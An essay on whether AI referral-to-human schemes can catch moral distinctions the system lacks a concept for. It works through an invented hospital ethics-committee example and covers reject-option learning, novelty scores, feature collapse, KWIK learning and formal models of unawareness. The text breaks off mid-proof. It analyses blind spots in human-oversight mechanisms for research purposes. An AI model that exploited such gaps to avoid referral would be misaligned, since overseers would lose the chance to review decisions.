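# Moral considerations an AI has no concept for, and whether referral to humans can catch them

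## How a moral question can be missed without being misjudged

Under a referral scheme, an AI system decides some cases itself and passes others to a human. Some AI safety proposals apply this to value questions, which are questions about what matters or what ought to be done. People agree about many such questions, and a system that has learned the agreed answers could act on them without asking. It would refer the unsettled ones to a person.

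Referral to humans depends on the system recognising that a question is unsettled, which it can do only with the concepts it already has. Sometimes a new case differs morally from all earlier cases in a way the system has no concept for. The system then describes the case just as it would describe cases that people settled long ago, so it treats the case as settled and does not refer it.

A system makes an omission when it does not draw the relevant moral distinction, or gives it no weight, so the question never arises. This differs from a classification error, in which the system has the distinction but puts the case on the wrong side of it. "Omission" here does not refer to the ethical contrast between acting and failing to act. The engineering literature on referral developed around classification errors, and it is far from obvious how much of it applies to omissions.

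### The steps of a referral scheme

Machine learning researchers have studied referral since about 1970 under the name "reject option", where rejecting a case means declining to answer it. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of the field, describe two components. A predictor produces answers, and a rejector estimates where those answers are likely to be wrong. A decision then runs roughly like this:

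1. A case comes in, as a form, a set of measurements or a request in words.
2. The system turns the case into a representation, the internal description from which it computes its decisions. The representation consists of features, each of them one respect in which the system can tell cases apart.
3. From the representation the system computes a score. It may be a measure of uncertainty, such as the probability that the system gives to its best answer, or a novelty score, a number for how unlike past cases the new case is.
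4. The system compares the score with a threshold that its designers chose.
5. If the score is on the safe side, the system decides. Otherwise a person does.

Some rejectors filter cases before the predictor runs, some run after it has produced its output, and some form a single model with the predictor, with "refer" as one more possible answer. In the survey's notation, all of them take the same list of features as input.

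The confidence threshold for referral comes from comparing expected losses. Suppose a mistake carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of θ, a number between 0 and one half. If the system gives its best answer the probability *p*, and *p* is accurate, then deciding alone has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so referral is better whenever *p* is below 1 − θ. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) uses this rule. With θ at 0.1, the system acts alone only when it is at least 90% confident. A higher threshold prevents more mistakes but sends more work to people. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to plot this trade-off, a curve of error rate against referral rate.

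Both the survey and the 2025 paper describe two grounds for referral. Ambiguity rejection covers cases whose features leave the right answer open, and novelty rejection covers cases unlike anything in the training data.

### An invented example

The following fictional example draws on a real dispute over donated blood. A hospital keeps blood samples from earlier studies, and researchers apply to use them. An AI system trained on the past decisions of the hospital's ethics committee approves each application, refuses it, or refers it to the committee. The system describes every application by three features: how clearly the donors' consent covers the proposed use, how easily someone could identify the donors, and how much benefit the research promises. It has no feature for what a finding implies about the donor's community.

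In the first of two applications, a company wants to test a marker for kidney disease, but some donors wrote on their consent forms that they wanted no commercial use. In the second, a university team wants to know how common a gene variant linked to alcoholism is among donors from one small valley. The valley donors signed a broad consent form, their samples carry codes instead of names, and the research could lead to better treatment. Finding that the variant is common could also stigmatize everyone in the valley, including children and people who never gave blood.

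| Step | Kidney study: classification error | Valley study: omission |
|---|---|---|
| Case comes in | Printed consent with a handwritten limit | Broad consent, all donors from one valley |
| Representation | Consent probably covers the use (wrong), donors hard to identify, high benefit | Consent clearly covers the use, donors hard to identify, high benefit (all correct) |
| Score | Confidence 0.70, because consent is only probable | Confidence 0.98, with many matching past cases |
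| Threshold of 0.90 | Below | Above |
| Result | The committee reads the form and corrects the error | The system approves, and the committee never hears of the study |

Luck plays a part in the kidney study, because nobody would have caught the mistake if the system had misread the handwriting with great confidence. Even then, the designers would have had something to repair, since the system contains a value for consent and that value would have been false. In the valley study, every value is true. Any threshold that refers it to the committee, even 0.99, would also refer every other application with the same three values, because applications with the same representation get the same score.

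A missing feature sometimes leaves a trace in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list it among the causes of ambiguity, because if something outside the features influences the answer, cases with the same features will have different answers. Suppose the records hold 1,000 earlier applications with the same three values as the valley study. If the committee refused 150 of them out of concern for a community, the system's confidence in approval drops to 0.85, and it refers all later applications with those values. If the committee refused only 20, the system's confidence is 0.98 and it approves all later ones, including those that resemble the 20. If the committee never thought about communities, the records contain no such refusals and no trace of the missing feature. Whether the system refers these cases therefore depends largely on whether the people who made the training decisions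 drew the distinction, and how often it mattered to them.

### Where the distinction gets lost

The fact about the valley can be lost at three points before the AI makes its decision. It may be missing from the input, present in the input but missing from the AI's representation, or represented but given no moral weight. Fixing a loss at one point does not fix a loss at another.

If the application form has no question about where the donors live, no improvement to the system's reasoning will help, and somebody has to change the form. Zhang and colleagues give a medical parallel. A community clinic without a CT scanner sees patients with a cough and shortness of breath, and records each of them as having asthma or pneumonia. A few have lung cancer, but a model trained on the clinic's records has no category for it. The clinic needs CT scans, because more records of the same kind would only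 repeat the misdiagnosis.

The paper's method has the learner set aside cases where its predictions are uncertain, test candidate features on a limited budget, and keep the feature that most reduces the combined penalty for errors and rejections. Two requirements matter for the moral case: a human must supply the list of candidate features, and poor performance must first prompt the search. The paper also assumes that confident predictions are safe. That may be a tolerable simplification for the clinic, but it assumes away the problem in the valley study, where the system is confident.

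Suppose the form has a box for free text, where the team wrote that all the donors come from the valley. The system reads the box for evidence about consent, identifiability and benefit and discards the rest. This loss is probably the easiest to repair, if someone thinks to do it, because the hospital still has the old forms and nobody has to collect anything new. Once someone adds a feature for community, the system can process every past application again and list the approvals that deserve a second look.

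The remaining possibility is that the system stores the donors' home district, perhaps because the hospital wants its studies to draw on all districts evenly, but does not use it in approval. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes the same pattern with pictures of animals. In the training set, all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. The features include nose shape, whiskers and eye shape, any of which could help tell dogs from cats, but colour alone separates the two groups perfectly, so a model may learn to use nothing else. Such a model labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

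In that situation, the designers have to decide how much the district should count, and in which circumstances, and give the system decided cases from which to learn this. Adding a new form or feature would not help. Unlike with the other two losses, a novelty score that draws on the whole representation could flag a study whose donors all share a district as statistically odd, but it would not indicate that the oddity matters morally.

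Lakkaraju and colleagues also offer a way to search for such errors. Their algorithm groups the cases that the model handled confidently by similarity of features and confidence. It then asks an "oracle", a source of correct answers, about a few cases from each group, and returns more often to the groups where it finds errors. They state that this works only if the available features can characterise the errors; otherwise, no learning algorithm would do better than blind search. Their oracle can also recognise a dog when shown one, but an ethics committee reviewing the valley study will supply the right answer only if one of its members thinks of the valley.

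### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

An unknown unknown is ordinarily something people do not know that they do not know. In machine learning, the term has a narrower meaning, which Lakkaraju and colleagues take from earlier work. It refers to a case that the model gets wrong with high confidence, while a known unknown is a case that it gets wrong with low confidence. Ordinary referral handles known unknowns quite well because low confidence triggers it.

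An "unknown unknown" in the technical sense is a high-confidence error, which need not be an omission. The model has the categories "dog" and "cat", and it puts the white dog in the wrong one. Judged by its answer, that is a classification error, even though the model made it by ignoring a feature. The lung cancer patients come closer to an omission, because the model has no category for them, but a scanner would show what is wrong with them, and everybody at the clinic knows what a correct diagnosis is. In the valley study, no instrument gives the answer, and the people in charge may not have asked the question. Measuring high-confidence errors is therefore useful where someone has the right answers, but it counts only the moral omissions that the person checking can already see.

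### Refinement and expansion

Economists and philosophers have studied how a reasoner overcomes unawareness, which means lacking the concept needed to consider a proposition. This is different from being uncertain whether the proposition is true. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) summarises Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, in which awareness can grow in two ways. Let Ω be the set of all possibilities the reasoner considers, and Σ₀ the collection of events it can tell apart within Ω. Refinement keeps Ω the same but replaces Σ₀ with a richer collection Σ₁, so that a known possibility splits into finer ones. Expansion enlarges Ω to Ω ∪ Ω′, where Ω′ holds possibilities outside all the known ones.

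Before anyone thinks about communities, the hospital's system puts applications with valid consent, low identifiability and high benefit in a single class. Dividing that class into studies that would yield a finding about a community and studies that would not is a refinement. Now suppose the system also has a fixed list of uses, such as measuring a protein, sequencing DNA and storing the sample. If a team proposes to grow nerve tissue from the blood cells, adding that use is an expansion, because no use on the list covers it.

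A scheme usually misses a distinction because its categories are too coarse. Every application has some state of consent, some degree of identifiability and some expected benefit, so every application gets a place in the scheme, however strange it is in other respects. The nerve tissue proposal may at least get stuck at intake, where a clerk has to look at it, but the valley study fits the scheme and can pass through without that check.

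Philosophers disagree about whether true expansion exists. On the common view, orthodox Bayesian theory (the standard account of how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence) cannot describe growing awareness without a "catch-all", a proposition that stands for whatever one has not thought of. Critics regard catch-alls as defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson replies that the orthodox theory describes growing awareness well, because awareness grows through an increase in one's "capacity of discernment". If she is right, an ideal reasoner's awareness grows only by refinement, but a practical system with a fixed list of uses can still encounter a proposal that the list leaves out.

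A natural way to carry probabilities across a refinement is to keep the total the same. If the undivided class had probability 0.30, its two parts might get 0.28 and 0.02. Karni and Vierø's principle, "reverse Bayesianism", requires that the ratio between the probabilities of any two events the reasoner already knew stay fixed as awareness grows. This does not settle how to divide the 0.30. *Refinement and Coarsening of Bayesian Networks* (2013) notes that a refinement adds information to a model, so someone has to judge the relative weights of the new distinctions.

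The committee approved a class of applications before anyone had split the class in two. We cannot infer from this that it would approve both halves, or that it would refuse either one.

### Values outside the range that formed them

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who often writes on the subject with Rebecca Gorman, finds the same difficulty in human values. People form their values in a limited range of circumstances, and outside that range it can be unclear what those values require. Armstrong calls such situations morally underdefined. One of his examples is secession at the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid it, but the question of whether the president could actively prevent it had never come up. Lincoln's predecessor held that the federal government had no such power, while Lincoln claimed war powers and used them, and both could point to precedents.

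Armstrong's remedy is value extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, describes the general skill as taking a concept, feature or goal from the context in which it was defined and extending it safely to a wider one. It calls the underlying problem "model splintering", in which features and concepts shift as the world changes. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong uses happiness as the example. Smiling, saying that one is happy and feeling content mostly occur together, so one word covers them all. When they don't, someone must decide which of them the word refers to. If it turns out that people who cannot form new memories lack "true" happiness, an AI with the goal of increasing happiness becomes free to sacrifice theirs.

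The post also contains a referral scheme. The AI considers many candidate reward functions *r*, each of them a possible reading of what people want. A candidate gets a weight *f*(*r*), which is larger the better it fits the examples that people have labelled and the simpler it is. Let *m*(*r*) be the highest expected reward, as *r* counts it, that the AI could achieve if it pursued *r* alone. The AI then computes

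∑ *f*(*r*) *m*(*r*) − *m*(∑ *f*(*r*) *r*).

The left-hand term is the weighted sum of each candidate's score under its own best policy. The right-hand term is the highest weighted score that any single policy can achieve. The difference is zero when one policy is best for all the candidates, and it grows as they conflict more. Suppose two candidates have a weight of ½ each, one counting clicks on "I'm happy" and the other counting smiles. If the AI must choose between a policy that brings one click and no smiles and a policy that brings one smile and no clicks, the difference is 1 − ½ = ½. Once the difference passes a threshold, the AI becomes more cautious or asks people for guidance.

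This is a sensible way to detect disagreement among known readings of a value, but it would give the hospital's system a zero. A reading of the committee's wishes that subtracts harm to communities is not a function of consent, identifiability and benefit, so it cannot be among the candidates, and the remaining candidates may all recommend approval. Armstrong does let his AI add features as it learns, such as one for smiling in the happiness example. But he assumes that the AI will add that feature, and catching an omission depends on what would make the AI add the missing one. The whole country could see that secession was a hard question. In the valley study, the problem arises earlier, before the system has identified any question to extrapolate an answer to.

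### Two questions

A system may be able to recognise that it lacks a concept a case calls for. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on reasoning with unknown possibilities, write that an agent has no control over which contingencies it is aware of, and that any growth in its awareness comes as a surprise. Yet agents apparently learn to tell in which situations such surprises are more likely. Similarly, the hospital's system might have grounds to expect gaps in its treatment of genetic studies without knowing what they are.

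A referral scheme could catch omissions without depending on the system to know what it has missed. For example, a rule that sends one in fifty applications to the committee at random would sometimes send the valley study. The committee members would still have to notice the valley themselves.

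## Why a novelty score cannot see what the representation leaves out

A system computes a novelty score by comparing its representation of a case with those of past cases, so a difference that doesn't change the representation can't change the score. This limits the score's use as a safeguard against omissions. A case that raises a new moral question will presumably differ from past cases in some way, and the score can flag it even if the system doesn't know which distinction it lacks, but only if the representation captures some of that difference.

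### The independence result

Let *M* be the omitted feature, with *M* = 1 for requests that bear on the interests of a community and *M* = 0 for all others. Let *Z* be the system's representation of a request and *s*(*Z*) its novelty score, where *s* can be any function. The system refers a request when the score passes a threshold.

Suppose that *Z* carries no information about *M*: the representations of community requests have the same distribution as the representations of all other requests. Applying the same function to both leaves the distributions of the scores identical too, and so

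P(refer | *M* = 1) = P(refer | *M* = 0) = P(refer).

Suppose the hospital's system handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 bear on community interests, and it refers the 500 with the highest scores. Because the representation does not distinguish those 100 from the rest, the system refers them at the same 5% rate, and we should expect about 5 of them to reach the committee, the same number as if the hospital had chosen 500 requests at random. The system will have referred those 5 for some other reason, such as an oddly worded consent form, and the committee will probably look at the form. To get 50 of the 100 in front of a person, the hospital would have to refer 5,000 requests.

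Complete independence is an extreme case. The representation often contains something that correlates with the missing feature. Suppose it includes the number of donors, and 40 of the 100 community requests involve very small donor groups, compared with 396 of the other 9,900. A rule that refers every request with a very small donor group sends 436 requests to the committee, including 40 of the 100. This is much better than the lottery, but only by luck, and the rule misses the 60 community requests with larger donor groups. Among requests with the same representation, *M* still makes no difference to which ones are referred.

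This kind of luck has a limit. The largest possible gap between the referral rates for community requests and other requests is the total variation distance between their representations. This is the largest difference, over all sets of representations, between the probability that a community request's representation falls in the set and the probability that another request's does. If donor numbers are the only thing that correlates with *M* here, the limit is 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.36, whichever score the designers choose.

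### Why training discards features

Someone chose the hospital system's three features by hand, whereas a neural network learns its own features from raw data. According to one theoretical argument, ordinary training pushes the network to discard information, though one might hope that learned features would keep more than hand-chosen ones.

The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about *A* in bits, and *H*(*A* | *B*) is the uncertainty that remains once *B* is known. Their mutual information is *I*(*A*; *B*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *B*), which is zero exactly when *A* and *B* are independent. The condition in the independence result is therefore *I*(*M*; *Z*) = 0. A feature that applies to 1 request in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so it can account for very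 little of the overall variation in past decisions, even if it affects some of them.

The information bottleneck is a theory of what a learner should keep. It treats learning as a trade-off between a compact representation *z* of the input *x* and good prediction of the label *y*. The learner minimises

*L* = *I*(*x*; *z*) − β *I*(*z*; *y*),

where the first term is the cost of storing information about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the exchange rate between them.

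*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to prove a theorem about training data that all come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite images. The theorem divides the input into class features, which determine the label, and domain features, which identify an image as, for example, an X-ray. A representation is "sufficient" if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label. If the class and domain features are statistically independent, any sufficient representation that minimises *L* has zero mutual information with the domain features.

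The proof compares representations by size, because all sufficient representations score equally on predicting the label and the smallest is therefore best. The network computes *z* from *x* with no added randomness, so the information stored, *I*(*x*; *z*), equals the entropy of *z*. Adding domain features makes the representation larger without improving prediction, and a network using domain features alone could not tell the classes apart. The best representation therefore contains only class features. The paper gives the example of Barney, a purple cartoon character, whom such a network might classify as a dinosaur because colour never helped it tell its training classes apart.

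Similarly, if the hospital's committee never refused a study for the sake of a community, nothing in its decisions would lead a learner that compresses its input to keep a feature for communities.

This result applies to an ideal learner, and real networks compress less thoroughly. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial compression using Fano's inequality, a standard result that low mutual information between two variables means a high error rate in guessing one from the other. A theorem about the training data also does not establish what a network will compute for an image unlike any in that data, so much of the argument depends on the experiments.

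### Medical images and handwritten digits

The experiments use eleven narrow datasets, including colon tissue, satellite photographs, playing cards and yoga poses. The researchers withheld about a third of each dataset's classes during training. They tested whether novelty scores could pick out images from the withheld classes ("in-domain" novelty) and images from unrelated collections, such as street numbers and photographs of textures ("out-of-domain" novelty).

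They report FPR@95, the share of ordinary images that the system flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the novel images. Lower is better. A score independent of novelty would have an FPR@95 of 95%, since it would flag both kinds of image at the same rate.

A network trained on colon tissue, with its confidence in its best answer as the score, had an FPR@95 of 38.2% on handwritten digits. This means that to catch 95% of the digits, a hospital would have to send 38.2% of its ordinary tissue images to a person, even though people can easily tell digits from tissue. The average over all eight unrelated collections was 53.0%, which the paper's abstract attributes to the digits alone. The network did well on chest X-rays, at 3.3%, but reached 96.1% on photographs of textures, which is no better than chance.

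The table gives averages over ten of the datasets. The trained network is a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. The frozen one is DINOv2, a general vision model trained on a wide variety of unlabeled images, with no further training on the narrow data.

| Representation and score | Out-of-domain FPR@95 | In-domain FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, confidence in best answer | 38.9% | 61.8% |
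| Trained network, Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Frozen network, distance to nearest training images | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Frozen network as a filter, then trained network, both with nearest images | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a representation lies from the centre of the nearest class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. On the colon data, it cut the out-of-domain average from 53.0% to 12.5% with the same network and features. No score can recover information that the features do not contain, so the trained features must have kept a fair amount of information about the domain, which the confidence score captured poorly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure mutual information directly and that a score can do badly even when the information is present. Their results are good evidence that narrow training loses domain information,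 but the evidence that it loses all of it is rather weak.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many novelty scores across several kinds of network and found that the geometry of the learned representation largely predicts which scores are competitive. Using eight measurements of that geometry, they could draw up a good shortlist of scores for a new network without showing it any novel data. Choosing a score this way can help a designer a lot, but only within the limits set by the representation.

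For moral omissions, the in-domain column is the better guide. The valley study arrives on the usual form from the usual sort of team, so it resembles a new type of tissue rather than a handwritten digit among tissue samples. To catch 95% of such cases, every system in the table has to flag at least about 60% of the ordinary ones. The frozen general network does worst, although it is almost perfect on unrelated images.

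A follow-up paper, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), explains the loss in terms of gradients, the signals used to adjust a network during training. If a feature does not vary with the label, the usual training objective supplies no gradient to preserve it, and regularisation, which penalises needless complexity, tends to remove it. For example, ResNet-50 describes each image with 2,048 numbers, but after training on six classes of colon tissue, those numbers varied in effectively 5.2 independent directions. Starting from a network with a richer representation does not prevent this, because further training on narrow data shrinks the representation again.

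The paper's remedy uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher. For each training image, the method removes the directions that separate the classes from the teacher's description, then trains the student network to predict both the class and what is left of the description. With the Mahalanobis score, this lowered the average FPR@95 of ResNet-50 from 25.55% to 13.94% out of domain and from 70.12% to 59.07% in domain. The teacher alone scored 1.09% out of domain and 81.21% in domain. Yang and colleagues call in-domain detection "largely unsolved" when the training data come from a single domain. The method also depends on a teacher that still has the lost feature. A general vision model can serve as that teacher for images, but it is unclear what could serve as one for a moral distinction that nobody has drawn yet.

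### Detecting the absence of the familiar

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes an explanation for why the better novelty scores for images work. A network's last layer contains many feature detectors, and for each class the network adds up their outputs using learned weights. The highest of these sums is a good novelty score because the image is probably new when it is low. According to the hypothesis, the score works mainly because new images lack familiar features. It does not detect new features, because the network has no detectors for them.

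They tested this by blurring the main object in each image and recording which detectors changed, to separate those that respond to the object from those that respond to the background. Then they showed the network 857 images of objects it had never been trained on and broke down each novelty score by type of detector. Detectors that normally respond to familiar objects but stayed quiet for these images explained virtually all the variation in the scores. For the image with the highest novelty score, they accounted for about 6.2 points of the total 7.5-point drop.

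If the hypothesis is right, blurring a familiar object should make it look novel. Blurring did lower the chance that the score ranked a novel image above a familiar one, from 67% to 54%, where 50% is guessing. Training on more categories should improve the score's accuracy, because it creates more detectors that can stay inactive when an image is novel. Adding 80 classes to the 10 known ones raised the same measure from 76% to 89%.

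Dietterich and Guyer compare these networks to the kittens in Blakemore and Cooper's (1970) experiment, which grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal stripes. Afterwards, a cat raised with vertical stripes would chase a rod held upright but ignore the same rod held flat.

They point out a weakness that matters a great deal for moral omissions. When a picture contains a familiar object next to a novel one, the familiar object activates all the expected detectors, so the score stays high and the novel object goes unnoticed. The valley study is similar. It has valid consent, coded samples and a promising medical benefit, so it activates every detector that normally responds to an acceptable application. Its implication for a new community adds something novel without removing any of these familiar features, so the score stays high.

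For images, Dietterich and Guyer suggest separating the objects and scoring each one, or building a general detector of interesting content and flagging any interesting region that activates too few known features. The moral equivalent is hard to specify, because a detector of morally interesting content would have to pick out the morally relevant parts of an application before anyone had named them.

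Radically new categories are easier to detect than new ones that resemble known categories. In *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, Lang (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to known ones that a network confuses them with high confidence. Many new moral questions may be hard to detect for the same reason, because they arise in practices that look almost exactly like accepted ones.

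### Disagreement among hypotheses

Other referral rules, such as Armstrong's, refer a question to a person when several hypotheses about the right answer disagree, rather than scoring its novelty. This seems more promising, because disagreement is a sign that the question is open, which is what a referral scheme needs to detect.

The clearest version is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the true answer. A wrong answer counts as a failure of the entire run, and the number of times the learner may output "I don't know" is limited. For a finite set of hypotheses and error-free answers, a simple algorithm works:

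1. Start with all the hypotheses.
2. For each new case, compute what every remaining hypothesis predicts.
3. If they agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, output "I don't know", receive the true answer, and delete the hypotheses that got it wrong.

In their example, one patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out whenever the first is present without the second. Ten regulars make 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, and so 90 hypotheses. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner needs to give that answer at most 89 times.

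Suppose, in an addition to the paper's example, that the instigator fights only on nights when the bar shows football, and that the learner did all its learning during the football season and narrowed the 90 hypotheses down to one. In summer it will keep predicting fights, because none of the hypotheses includes football. With one hypothesis left there can be no disagreement, so the learner will never output "I don't know". It receives true answers only after that output, so it will not discover its mistake. Summer nights during the learning period would not have exposed the mistake either. The learner outputs "I don't know" only when its hypotheses disagree, and with two possible answers, at least one hypothesis will match whichever answer it receives. A summer night without a fight could make the learner delete the correct pair, and the remaining hypotheses would still fit every answer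 it had received. In this example, the learner therefore never encounters misfit, which is data that no available hypothesis explains well.

More generally, if every hypothesis computes its prediction from *Z*, then the amount of disagreement is also a function of *Z*, so the independence result applies to it as it does to any other score. The hypotheses may well disagree about a community request because its consent form is odd, but they cannot disagree because of the community itself, which *Z* does not represent.

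KWIK's guarantee of accuracy assumes that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. Li and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the true rule is outside the class. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a 2015 paper, argues that the no-mistakes requirement makes no sense in that case. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) reviews a relaxed KWIK framework that permits a fixed number of errors, but the analysis of that framework also assumes that the true rule is available. The 2017 paper drops this assumption for its own method and gives guarantees about regret, which compares the learner's losses with those of the best rule in the class. If the best rule in the class ignores communities, a learner with low regret can ignore them too.

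An enormous hypothesis class that covers every feature anyone might care about might avoid the problem, but it would produce a huge number of referrals. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* notes that with n yes-or-no features, a KWIK learner may in the worst case need 2ⁿ − 1 examples before it can predict with certainty. For twenty features, that is over a million.

AI alignment researchers have taken up the same idea. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, described the problem of making a learner detect cases that its training data leave underdetermined and ask people about them, which is called inductive ambiguity identification. The Alignment Forum post *reliable prediction* considers a powerful system that predicts people's answers to yes-or-no questions, and proposes using its predictions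 only where they are reliable and collecting human answers everywhere else. It discusses KWIK as one approach and warns that a learner free to choose its own questions may pick "weird" ones instead of informative ones. These proposals are sensible for classification errors, but the limit on disagreement still applies to them when the error is an omission.

One possible remedy is to combine models that use different features. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from modelling uncertainty over a fixed set of features, and conclude that an ensemble, a group of models that vote, should explore different representations. If each of five models had an independent 10% chance of learning a feature for communities, the chance that at least one learned it would be about 41%. A rule that referred a case whenever any model dissented could then catch the valley study. But the chances are probably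 not independent, because training on the same decisions favours discarding the same features. There is a hint of this in the teacher-guided experiments. When the student was also a DINOv2, and so began with the teacher's features, its out-of-domain Mahalanobis figure barely changed, from 22.30% to 21.46%.

### Representations that encode almost everything

A reader could fairly object that all this concerns small classifiers, and that nobody would build a referral scheme for value questions on one. A large language model has learned from texts about genetics, rural life and stigma, so its representation of the valley study will almost certainly reflect where the donors live, and probably also what a finding could mean for their neighbours. In that case *I*(*M*; *Z*) is well above zero, and the independence result does not apply to the representation as a whole.

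I think this reply is largely correct about encoding. But the decision to refer depends on *s*(*Z*), and that score can be independent of information the representation contains, as in the hospital system that stored donors' home districts but did not use them. If the vision results carry over to language models, which is an open question, fine-tuning on a narrow record of approvals could also remove part of a model's initially rich representation. If the representation stays intact, the remaining problem is how the score weighs what is encoded.

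Making the score respond to every difference would help only a little, because it would also respond to hundreds of differences that don't matter, such as an unusual typeface or a freezer of a new make. Suppose the representation contains 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each true of 1 request in 100, and one of them is *M*. The average request then has ten rare features, and fewer than one in 10,000 has none, so a rule that referred every request with a rare feature would refer practically all of them. A rule that referred only requests with sixteen or more would send about 5% to the committee. A community request has *M* and, on average, ten others, which raises its chance of referral to about 8%. Of the 100 community requests, 8 would reach a person instead of 5. Real features are neither independent nor equally rare, but the same problem arises with them.

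To do better, the score has to give the donors' community more weight than the freezer, which requires some knowledge of what matters. The training data might supply this knowledge. Suppose a system learns who may fly at a paragliding event from examples in which every pilot is either both licensed and experienced or neither. It could detect that the two properties always occurred together and, correctly, leave the decision to a human when a pilot has only one of them.

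But other properties, such as the pilots' names, may have separated the two groups just as well. With ten pilots in the training set, a yes-or-no feature that is true or false at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the licences perfectly. Among 100,000 such features, about 98 will match by chance. A system that refused to judge whenever any of these features disagreed with the licence would refuse to judge almost everyone. It would have to start out treating experience as a more natural thing to care about than a name. This may be possible, since some concepts do seem more natural than others, and learning systems often generalise as though they were.

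More data also help, and with thirty pilots, accidental matches almost disappear. But more data of the same kind cannot rule out features that never varied. If no pilot in the training set flew at night, the examples cannot show whether flying at night matters, and the same is true of every other property that all the training cases shared.

In an online discussion, one participant compared a diamond with a surgical patient. A system that guards a diamond learns that the diamond's position and orientation in the vault don't matter, and turning the diamond into its mirror image would presumably be fine too. A surgical system likewise learns that small changes in a patient's position are harmless, but a mirror-imaged patient would starve because they could not live on any food on Earth. Mirroring is the same geometrical operation in both cases and is equally absent from the training data. The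 participant concluded that a referral scheme needs to detect whether a case is out of distribution "with respect to our values".

One could treat mirror-imaging as novel in both cases and accept some needless questions about diamonds. The system would still need a reason to single out mirror-imaging from all the other changes it has never encountered, most of them as trivial as new lighting in the vault. Forbidding every highly sophisticated plan would avoid that choice, but the system would then fall behind less careful competitors.

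## What an agent can know about its own missing concepts

A system might reason about its own limits even when nothing about a case looks new to it, as a sensible person allows for things she has not thought of. Economists and logicians have studied how far such reasoning can go. An early difficulty was that the usual mathematical model of knowledge seems unable to represent an agent who is unaware of something.

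### A model with two states

The model has a set Ω of states, each a full description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states. In state ω the agent considers the states in a set *P*(ω) possible, and she knows an event *E* if all of them belong to *E*. The states in which she knows *E* are therefore

*K*(*E*) = {ω : *P*(ω) ⊆ *E*}.

¬*K*(*E*) contains the remaining states, where she does not know *E*. *K*(*E*) and ¬*K*(*E*) are both sets of states, so they are events too, and she can know or fail to know each of them.

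Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the model with a story about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. A shortened version needs only two states, with possibility sets that Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, gives as an example. In state *a* an intruder came and the dog barked. In state *b* nobody came and the dog stayed quiet. Watson notices barking but overlooks silence, so *P*(*a*) = {*a*} and *P*(*b*) = {*a*, *b*}. Then:

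- *K*({*a*}) = {*a*}, so Watson knows of an intruder only in state *a*.
- ¬*K*({*a*}) = {*b*}, so in state *b* he does not know {*a*}.
- *K*({*b*}) = ∅, because neither possibility set lies inside {*b*}. In state *b* he therefore doesn't know that he doesn't know {*a*}.

People who are merely uncertain usually know that they are. In state *b*, Watson doesn't know that he doesn't know {*a*}, as though the question had never occurred to him. The economists Modica and Rustichini used this double ignorance to define unawareness: *U*(*E*) = ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*). By their definition, *U*({*a*}) = {*b*}.

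The problem appears when *U* is applied to Watson's own unawareness. His unawareness of {*a*} is the event {*b*}, and *U*({*b*}) is empty, because in both states he knows that he does not know {*b*}. So in state *b* he is unaware of {*a*} but aware that he is unaware of it, which makes little sense. Dekel and colleagues' own version, which has a third state and a cat that howls at strange dogs, fails in the same way.

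### Three conditions that leave no room for unawareness

Dekel and colleagues therefore set down what any notion of unawareness should satisfy, whatever its definition:

- **Plausibility**, *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*): an agent who is unaware of *E* does not know *E*, and does not know that she doesn't know it.
- **KU introspection**, *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅: she never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
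- **AU introspection**, *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)): if she is unaware of *E*, she is also unaware of being unaware of *E*.

Their example is a person who orders a house without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the driveway she wants. She doesn't know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say she knows that she doesn't know about them. If the builder asked whether the city allows the driveway, she would realize at once that she didn't know, because the question would have made her aware of the issue.

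The model also has a property called necessitation, *K*(Ω) = Ω, which means that the agent knows whatever is true in every state. The argument against unawareness then takes four steps:

1. Suppose the agent is unaware of *E*. By AU introspection, she is unaware of being unaware of *E*.
2. By plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of *E*.
3. By KU introspection, "she does not know that she is unaware of *E*" is true in every state, so as an event it is Ω. Step 2 therefore implies that she does not know Ω.
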